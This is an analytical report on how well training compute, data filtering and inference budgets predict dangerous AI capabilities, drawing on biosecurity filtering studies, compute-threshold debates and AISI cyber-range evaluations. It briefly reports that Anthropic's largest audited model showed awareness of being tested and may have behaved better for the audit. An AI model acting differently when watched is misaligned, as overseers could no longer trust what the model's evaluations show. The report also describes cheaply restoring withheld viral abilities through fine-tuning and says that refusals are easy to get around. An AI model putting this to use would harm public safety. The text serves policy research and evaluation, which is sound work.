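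The gap widened as the models grew, because the unfiltered ones kept improving at medicine while the filtered ones improved much more slowly. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), by AE Studio with Anthropic, also reports that filtering "scales favorably", in models of up to 5 billion parameters. If the trend continues, differences in content will explain more of the variation between large models than between small ones. However, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studied the removal of low-quality rather than hazardous text, found that sufficiently large models extract useful information even from very noisy data. A large model might therefore learn more than a small one would from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses.

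The newer results on filtering are worst for durability. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model with about a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers after further training on 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. *Deep Ignorance* measured answers to hard questions, a tougher test than predicting the next word of a paper, so the two results may be compatible. Still, it would be rash to assume that filtered models in general can resist 300 million tokens of further training.

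Outsiders rarely learn what a developer removed from its training data. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of its 2025 open model, but Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune, in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), that the big companies "don't really tell you anything" about such filtering. Filtering also varies between developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filtering for individual harms to future work. Content may predict hazardous knowledge better than token count does, but for most models a regulator would have to ask the developer what the training data contains.

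### Missing knowledge and missing skill

A model trained on filtered data can still use information it is given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included a summary of a relevant paper. A search tool would have a similar effect, though the team fairly points out that a person could run the search without the model, so the uplift may be small. The uplift would be larger if the model could explain or combine papers that the person could not follow. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien warns that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will not hold as models become more capable.

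O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works against hazards that depend on precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not against those that come from broad habits of response. Their evidence comes from tests of a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered version, and it was more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers.

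Cyberattack falls between these cases. A developer can remove write-ups of particular exploits, but finding a flaw in a program depends on understanding programs, and no company will remove ordinary code from the training data of a model it sells to programmers. In the AE Studio experiments, removing cybersecurity text made models worse at predicting such text. The researchers measured only prediction, so it is unknown whether the models also became worse at carrying out attacks. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Political persuasion is probably the hardest of the three hazards to filter out, because almost everything people write contains some argument.

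### Models trained on DNA and proteins

Models of biological sequences learn to predict strings of DNA or protein letters much as language models predict text, but their token counts measure a different kind of data. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that Evo 2, the best-known DNA model, trained on 9 trillion base pairs, with each DNA letter treated as one token. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) notes that another model, GENERator, puts six letters in a token. The same genome would therefore yield a sixth as many tokens for GENERator as for Evo 2. Evo 2's total is about the same as that of Nemotron-4, which learned from text, but the two models' hazards have little in common. A US order of 2023, since revoked, set a lower compute threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models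 trained mainly on biological sequences.

Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, out of its training data. As intended, the model performs poorly on such sequences, and no better than chance on some tasks, according to ScienceBlog. NVIDIA lists the same exclusion for the first Evo, which had a thirtieth of the data, so training on thirty times as much DNA did not make up for the missing viral genomes. Larger models also did little better on viruses. In *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests on viral genomes, versions of Evo 2 with 1, 7 and 40 billion parameters matched short viral gene sequences at rates of 26.9%, 26.9% and 27.3%, where guessing among the four DNA letters would give about 25%.

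Nobody has published a version of Evo 2 trained with the excluded viruses, so the effect of excluding them cannot be measured directly. Maiwald and colleagues measured the effect of excluding viral data in protein models. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, training each size with and without viral proteins on about 315 billion tokens. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein and were scored on how well their rankings agreed with laboratory measurements (1 is perfect agreement).

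| Proteins tested | Gain from smallest to largest model, full data | Gain, viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Non-viral | +0.232 | +0.231 |

Without the viral data, making the models larger improved their scores on viral proteins only about a third as much as usual, but improved their scores on other proteins nearly as much as usual. Each model was trained only once. Maiwald and colleagues also stress that these scores measure prediction and not the ability to cause harm.

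The exclusions have not proved durable. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, improved some of the withheld abilities in Evo 2, and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that leaving data out of an open model slows or deters misuse without blocking it. Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all of the lost performance in their protein models. The most expensive case took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and cost less than $80. That was about 0.4% of the model's original training compute, too small an increase to show up in any rounded official figure.

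## How well does training compute predict dangerous capabilities?

Training compute is roughly six times the product of a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it trained on, so it reflects both model size and the amount of training data, which neither count does alone. Governments have also written laws that rely on training compute, so errors in using it to predict dangerous capabilities have practical consequences.

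### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case that training compute predicts risk. They argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but they concede that none of these links is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. On some tasks models do worse as loss falls, at least for a while, and an ability can seem to appear suddenly even though loss has fallen smoothly. These imperfections compound. If the relationships were linear and their errors independent, three correlations of 0.9 would give a correlation of 0.73 between compute and risk, and three of 0.7 would give only 0.34.

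Supporters of compute thresholds use compute, despite its flaws as a predictor, mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training, and so can tighten security before there is a model to steal. Compute also tracks the cost of training. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, using an optimistic rental price for chips. A high threshold therefore spares small companies and universities, though this protection weakens over time because the compute a dollar buys has doubled about every two years.

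Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article defending such cutoffs, argues that without some easy way to filter models, developers would have to run expensive hazard tests on thousands that almost certainly pose no danger. Most substitutes for compute, such as the number of users, are known only after release. On this view, compute only needs to identify the few models in which a new danger is likely to appear first, not rank every model correctly. That seemed a safe assumption in 2024, because GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had similar abilities and their developers had used similar amounts of compute.

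### Compute against a test of hazardous biology

Few models have both a usable compute estimate and a published score on the same hazard test. For WMDP's biology questions, six models have both. The scores for Yi-34B and GPT-4 come from Li and colleagues' 2024 paper, and the other four come from O'Brien and colleagues. The compute figures are 6ND (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens) for every model except GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training data, so its figure is Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

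| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, strict filter | 3.1 × 10²² | 40% |
| *Deep Ignorance*, lighter filter | 3.1 × 10²² | 41% |
| *Deep Ignorance*, no filter | 3.1 × 10²² | 53% |
| Yi-34B | 6 × 10²³ | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 82% |

Across a 650-fold range of training compute, models trained with more compute generally score higher, but most of the gain comes at the lower end of the range. Llama 3.1 8B used 23 times as much compute as the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model and scored about 20 points higher. GPT-4 used nearly 30 times as much compute as Llama and scored only 10 points higher. The three *Deep Ignorance* models' scores differ by up to 13 points, even though all three used the same amount of compute.

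Counting errors at a compute cutoff requires choosing which score is worrying, and there is no agreed level. The counts below are simple arithmetic on the table, using two arbitrary levels. Neither research team published these counts. A miss is a model that reaches the score but falls below the compute cutoff, and a false alarm is a model that reaches the cutoff but not the score.

| Score treated as worrying | Errors at 10²⁵ FLOP | Errors at 10²⁶ FLOP |
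|---|---|---|
| 70% or more (three models) | 2 misses, 0 false alarms | 3 misses, 0 false alarms |
| 80% or more (one model) | 0 misses, 0 false alarms | 1 miss, 0 false alarms |

A cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP makes no errors at one level but misses two of three models at the other. Neither cutoff produces a false alarm, but this is weak evidence because only one model is above either cutoff. A very large model trained on carefully filtered text could easily be a false alarm.

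Nobody outside the companies can extend this table to the leading models of 2026. Anthropic, for example, did not disclose Claude Opus 5's parameter count or the details of its training data, according to *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter.

Training compute predicts persuasiveness less well. It had no reliable effect on persuasion among the commercial models in the conversational experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, so it is of little use for identifying the most persuasive of the models the public uses.

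### Hooker's objections

The best-known critique of compute cutoffs, Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing too fast for a fixed threshold. Her main evidence is that small models kept overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

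Some of her examples count against parameter count more than against compute. She noted that Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. But BLOOM was trained on only 366 billion tokens, using about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly half the total for Llama 3 8B. Falcon 180B is better evidence against compute. It was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3 8B outperformed it with a fifth of the compute, and the two models were released within about eight months of each other.

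Hooker also objected that a FLOP total doesn't measure how a model behaves. Two models can have the same total although only one has had safety training. This is true, but it matters less for a filter aimed at capability, because refusals are easy to get around. There is even some evidence that the propensity to misbehave falls as compute rises. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, includes an internal automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, scores for misaligned behavior fell steadily from 3.19 for the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan called this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most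 awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for the audit.

Another objection was that regulators had not specified how to count training compute. Hooker asked whether the total for a mixture-of-experts model should include every expert or only the active ones. Counting the active ones is enough, because 6ND with active parameters already includes every operation the experts perform. Her other cases are harder. Developers often take a model that someone else has released and train it further, and they sometimes average several models or chain them together, which makes it unclear whose operations belong in the total.

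Hooker's critics largely agree with her on biology. Hooker pointed out that the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the revoked US order's lower cutoff for biological models about sixfold without posing a clearly different risk, and that a developer could avoid the lower cutoff by keeping biological data under half of the total. Heim and Koessler were also unsure that a compute cutoff made sense for biological models. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, data quality matters more, and there is little research on how these tools scale. The later experiments with viral data in protein models support this doubt.

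Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of compute in the laws, which is to decide which models deserve a closer look. That is a good answer to the complaint that compute is imprecise, but it does not address her complaint that no government had justified the specific thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. They conceded that the right level was highly uncertain. Hooker proposed combining an index of several other measures with a cutoff that moves each year to catch a fixed percentile of new models. A moving percentile would keep the number of flagged models manageable, but it would flag the same share each year whether all the new models were harmless or most were dangerous.

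Her remaining objections, that efficiency would erode any fixed number and that training FLOP omit much of what makes models capable, have aged best.

### How algorithmic progress wears out a cutoff

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with C₀ FLOP. If the compute needed for that ability halves every h months, then after t months a developer needs only

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

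A cutoff T stops covering the ability reliably once C(t) falls to T. Solving for t gives the length of time the cutoff works:

t = h × log₂(C₀ / T)

The standard historical estimate of h comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a wide uncertainty range of roughly 2 to 22 months. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to progress than better methods did, which supports the case for compute in that period.

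More recent estimates are rougher. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability halves about every six months. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical capability that initially requires 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Halving time | Months until the ability fits under 10²⁶ FLOP | Months until it fits under 10²⁵ FLOP |
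|---|---|---|
| 2 months (lower end, Ho and colleagues) | 4 | 11 |
| 6 months (Amodei's guess, 2025) | 12 | 32 |
| 8 months (central estimate, Ho and colleagues) | 16 | 43 |
| 22 months (upper end, Ho and colleagues) | 44 | 117 |

At the six-month rate, a law with a cutoff of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover every model with this ability for one year. Lowering the cutoff tenfold would add 3.3 halvings, or 20 months, but would require examining many more models. After either period, the cutoff would still cover some models with the ability, because some developers will go on using more compute than they need. The cutoff may last long enough if its purpose is only to catch the first model with a new ability, but not if it is meant to catch every model that could help an attacker, because it fails just when such models become cheap enough to spread.

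The formula assumes the same halving time for every capability, which is probably wrong. Ho and colleagues measured text prediction, not exploit-writing or virology. Li's 2026 test also suggests that progress is much faster in reasoning than in recall of obscure facts. A cutoff may therefore become outdated quickly for cyberattacks and slowly for rare biological knowledge, though nobody has measured the halving time for either.

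Researchers also disagree about how to measure the overall rate. One approach is to remove improvements one at a time and measure how much worse training becomes. The comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that a 2025 study of this kind tested only six of more than 40 innovations. The study left out Muon, a training algorithm that the comment credits with doubling efficiency by itself.

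Progress may have sped up in 2026. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the testing organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Larger training runs could explain part of this speed-up, so it is not a direct estimate of h. Scores on a broad capability index did not speed up as much, which suggests that the link between loss and capability is not constant either.

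### Why some FLOP matter more than others

Adding up FLOP treats every operation as equally useful. This mattered little when European legislators drafted the AI Act, because pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute. Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, described three ways total FLOP has since become less informative.

Compute used for reinforcement learning can add far more capability than the same amount used for pre-training. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and some of the gain came from letting o1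 think for longer. But using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved 10% of the problems on a 2024 mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that those steps took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

These returns to reasoning training may not last. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of total compute, it needs only one tenfold increase to catch up. According to a guess in the forum comment *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, it had nearly done so for xAI's Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5. Once it catches up, compute for reinforcement learning cannot keep growing much faster than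 a company's whole supply of chips. Its advantage per FLOP will probably shrink too, since developers tend to collect the easiest gains first. So far, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* has found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress, apparently driven by reasoning models.

The second problem Epoch AI identifies is that the official total leaves out some compute entirely. The most important case is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can learn the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which carries much more information than the single correct token used in ordinary pre-training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models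 partly this way.

A hypothetical example shows how much a model's training compute depends on the counting rule. A teacher model with 400 billion active parameters is trained on 50 trillion tokens, then processes 15 trillion tokens to produce training data for a student model with 20 billion active parameters. Producing that data requires only the forward pass, so it takes 2ND operations rather than the 6ND needed for training, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens.

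| What the count includes | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| That, plus the teacher's lessons | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Both, plus the teacher's training | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

The student is below both common cutoffs under the first rule, between them under the second and above both under the third. None of these results is obviously correct. Counting the teacher's compute in full would add the same 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to every student that learned from it, including very weak ones, while leaving it out would ignore what the student learned from the teacher.

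Synthetic data raises the same difficulty. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write much of the training text for its small model phi-4. Epoch AI estimates that this took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4, and describes the case as extreme. The European AI Act counts synthetic data generation in the total, while the US order did not. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI had models create whole practice tasks, including tools and marking schemes, and no current rule clearly covers the compute this used. Developers also train separate reward models to judge answers during reinforcement learning. The compute for those is also left out of the total, although better judging leads to a more capable model.

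A model's abilities in use also depend on its tools and on inference compute, which training FLOP doesn't measure.

Heim and Koessler had partly anticipated this. They wanted regulators to count only pre-training compute but to set the cutoff with room for later improvements, perhaps a factor of ten. They expected post-training to improve models, but not enough to overtake those with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that companies were turning to other methods just as governments were writing laws based on pre-training scale.

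### Capable models with less compute

Epoch AI still expected the most advanced abilities to appear in the models with the most compute, but OpenAI's releases in 2025 did not fit that pattern well. As of May 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 had the largest known pre-training runs, but Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) judged that neither seemed much better than models trained with far less compute. It also said that GPT-4.5 was stronger than OpenAI's other models in many respects and probably lacked very effective reinforcement learning.

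Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It attributed this to OpenAI focusing on post-training a smaller model. OpenAI has not published a total for either model. If the estimate is right, ranking the two by training compute would put GPT-4.5 first, although it is older and generally weaker.

Kaplan's article allows a similar comparison using pretraining loss, which measures how well pretraining went, regardless of how much compute it used. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many general benchmarks.

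| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so only models from the same company are comparable in that column. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that the index scores also come from different test configurations. The pattern within each company is still clear. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores differ by 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pre-training than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

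This is evidence against Heim and Koessler's forecast, although it does not strictly refute it. They ruled out leaps over several orders of magnitude of compute, and the gap between GPT-4.5 and the model underneath o3 was probably closer to one order of magnitude. It is a more serious problem for their advice to count only pre-training compute, because a regulator who followed that advice would have examined GPT-4.5 before o3.

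OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies use loss as a shared measure. Its main advantage over compute is that it reflects gains in efficiency, and a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) favoured it for that reason. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. It does not capture reinforcement learning, and it is easy to manipulate. A developer could make its loss look worse without making the finished product any less useful, whereas compute is harder to disguise.

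The strongest evidence against a high compute cutoff came from Anthropic on 4 December 2026. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases considerably less, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, says McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a cutoff of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss capable models. McCandlish and Kaplan had led the 2020 scaling paper that first made size and compute look like reliable predictors of a model's performance.

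The statement fits what Anthropic had said before. Willison (2025) reproduces a note saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that would buy a few times 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic also said then that future models would be much bigger, which makes the later disclosure more surprising.

But McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and no counting method. According to a forum post about the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether Anthropic counts synthetic data, the training of any teacher model, or earlier training when it builds a new version from an old one. As the distillation example shows, those choices can change a total by a factor of ten or more.

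"Most" may also exclude the models that matter most. Vladimir Nesov argued in a reply to that post that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* put Mythos at around 10²⁷ FLOP. It assumed 200,000 H100 chips, which could together perform about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Running them for three months at 40% of peak speed would give 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The chip count and run length are both guesses. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 models but lowered the figure after McCandlish's statement, so outside estimates like these can easily be several times too high.

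Even on the cautious reading, a cutoff of 10²⁶ FLOP misses some models at or near the frontier. These models may not be dangerous, and McCandlish published no hazard scores with the claim. But the argument for using compute as a first filter was that it would at least find the most capable models, whatever those models could do. A cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP, which Anthropic now favours for large developers, would probably catch more of them.

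Kaplan went further, according to 机器之心, and suggested that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If so, the total computing power a company controls may predict who will build the most capable models better than the FLOP used to train any one model. But a regulator could not use that total to decide which of a company's models to test.

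## How much more can a model do after training has ended?

A model's parameter count, training tokens and training compute stop changing when training ends, but its abilities can still grow. Users can give it more inference compute or a search engine, programmers can improve the software around it, and anyone with a copy of the parameters can fine-tune it. Only fine-tuning adds to the training metrics, and usually very little.

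Much of the extra ability comes from running the model as an agent. In a loop, the model writes a command, a surrounding program (often called a scaffold or harness) executes it and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step. Because the model processes much of the earlier exchange again at each step, a long task can use tens of millions of tokens. At 2N operations per token, putting 50 million tokens through DeepSeek-V3 would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of its training compute.

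### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 2% and k = 100, this gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. A model that fails 49 times out of 50 would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a better than even chance in 35.

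Real models usually gain less than this, because a 2% success rate is normally an average over many tasks. Suppose a model solves two of 100 tasks on its first try. With a hundred tries at each task, it would solve about 87 if it had a 2% chance on every task, but still only two if it always solves the same two and never solves the others. A model's attempts tend to fail together because they share the same gaps in knowledge and the same habits. In a real attack, an early failure may also alert the defender and make later attempts harder.

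In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit answers repeatedly on five tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. When the models received no feedback, at least 92% of runs on four of the tests ended because the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. Some of those answers were correct, but the models were clearly not producing a new idea each time.

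Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognise a success. An attacker can check an exploit in seconds by seeing whether it opens the target system. Someone with a hundred candidate laboratory protocols, two of which work, might need months of lab work to find those two. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, resubmitting answers added 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9 when they were not. Even the 9 points overstate the benefit, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its answers was correct. On the medical test, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

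The same number of tokens can go to one long run or several short ones. Splitting them across ten separate runs raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. Short runs can't finish work that takes many steps, and on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, splitting made little difference on average and three of the newer models did worse.

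### Token budgets and cyberattacks

A larger token budget is well suited to cyberattack tasks, because the model can test its work and try something else when it fails. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests run with Irregular, a security testing company, in which models had up to 50 million tokens for each attempt. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

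McFadyen and colleagues combined these cyber results with their own tests. The short cyber tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | Largest budget (tokens) | Effect of a larger budget | Had gains levelled off? |
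|---|---|---|---|
| 71 short cyber tasks | 50 million | About 8% of tasks solved only above 10 million | No, for all ten models |
| The Last Ones | 100 million | No model finished with less than 30 million | No, for three of five models |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 10 million | +11.7 points from 1 million | Mostly not, for newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | +11.9 points from 64,000 | For most models |
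| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | +0.3 points from 16 million | Mixed |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 10 million | +0.3 points from 16,000 | Yes, for all six models |

A curve counted as "not levelled off" if its latest slope was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low bar. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, two extra successes in the final doubling of the budget would be enough. But all ten models are unlikely to have passed by luck, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that the latest models scored higher still with budgets above 100 million tokens. Results on HealthBench were flat, so more tokens don't help everywhere. The cause may be a lack of medical knowledge, which longer reasoning cannot supply, or a limit of the automated grading.

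The budget also changes how far apart two models appear. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, gave models up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and levelled off within the budget, at a high but not perfect average. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability.

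AISI has since built a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Extra inference is therefore not a full substitute for a better model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI expects that larger budgets, better scaffolds or a human guide could improve these results. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended.

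### Putting a number on the gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), introduced a common unit for improvements of this kind: the compute-equivalent gain, or the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to improve performance by the same amount. If a model with a search tool scores as well as a similar model trained with five times the compute, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

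Davidson and colleagues applied this method to other researchers' published results on tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. Most of the techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. A technique's gain on one task is a poor guide to its gain on another. The method also needs a family of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, to show what more training would have achieved, and outsiders no longer have such a family for leading models.

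AISI's work on time horizons provides a more recent measurement in different units. A model's time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models in mid-2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon on short cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

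That sevenfold gain is 2.8 doublings. AISI had estimated in February that the horizon at the smaller budget was doubling every 4.7 months, so a twentyfold larger budget raised the horizon about as much as 13 months of progress in the models. This conversion is rough because a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond the longest task in the suite, which takes a human 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also beat the earlier trend, and if progress has become faster, the same gain equals fewer months.

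The software around the model can matter as much as the number of tokens. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score roughly tripled when the company kept the reasoning and condensed the older messages instead. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that the harness caused the low score, and puzzle games do not test dangerous capabilities. Still, the comparison is unusually clean because the model was the same and the higher score took fewer output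 tokens.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Outsiders can fine-tune an open model, so its abilities at release may understate the danger. Before releasing the open model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how much more dangerous fine-tuning could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company simulated a capable attacker by training the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattack.

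For biology, the team trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cyberattacks, the team trained it on capture-the-flag exercises in a coding environment. The team then compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and leading open models from other developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

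The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both areas. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biology capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI cited these findings in its decision to release the model.

The design is much better than testing only the model as released, and OpenAI's staff were probably more skilled at reinforcement learning than most attackers would be. But the result is a worst case only for the methods of 2025, and people can now run the same model with better scaffolds and much larger token budgets. The comparison with other open models also measures only added risk, so a dangerous model would pass if the others were just as dangerous.

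### Ord's argument and the question of cost

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that a shift towards inference compute could undermine governance based on training-compute thresholds. Such thresholds rest on the assumption that most of a model's ability comes from training, so that training compute indicates what the model can do. If users can increase a model's ability by using more compute each time they run it, a model trained with less compute than the threshold may perform like one above it. The regulator cannot correct for this at training time, because users decide later how much inference compute to use.

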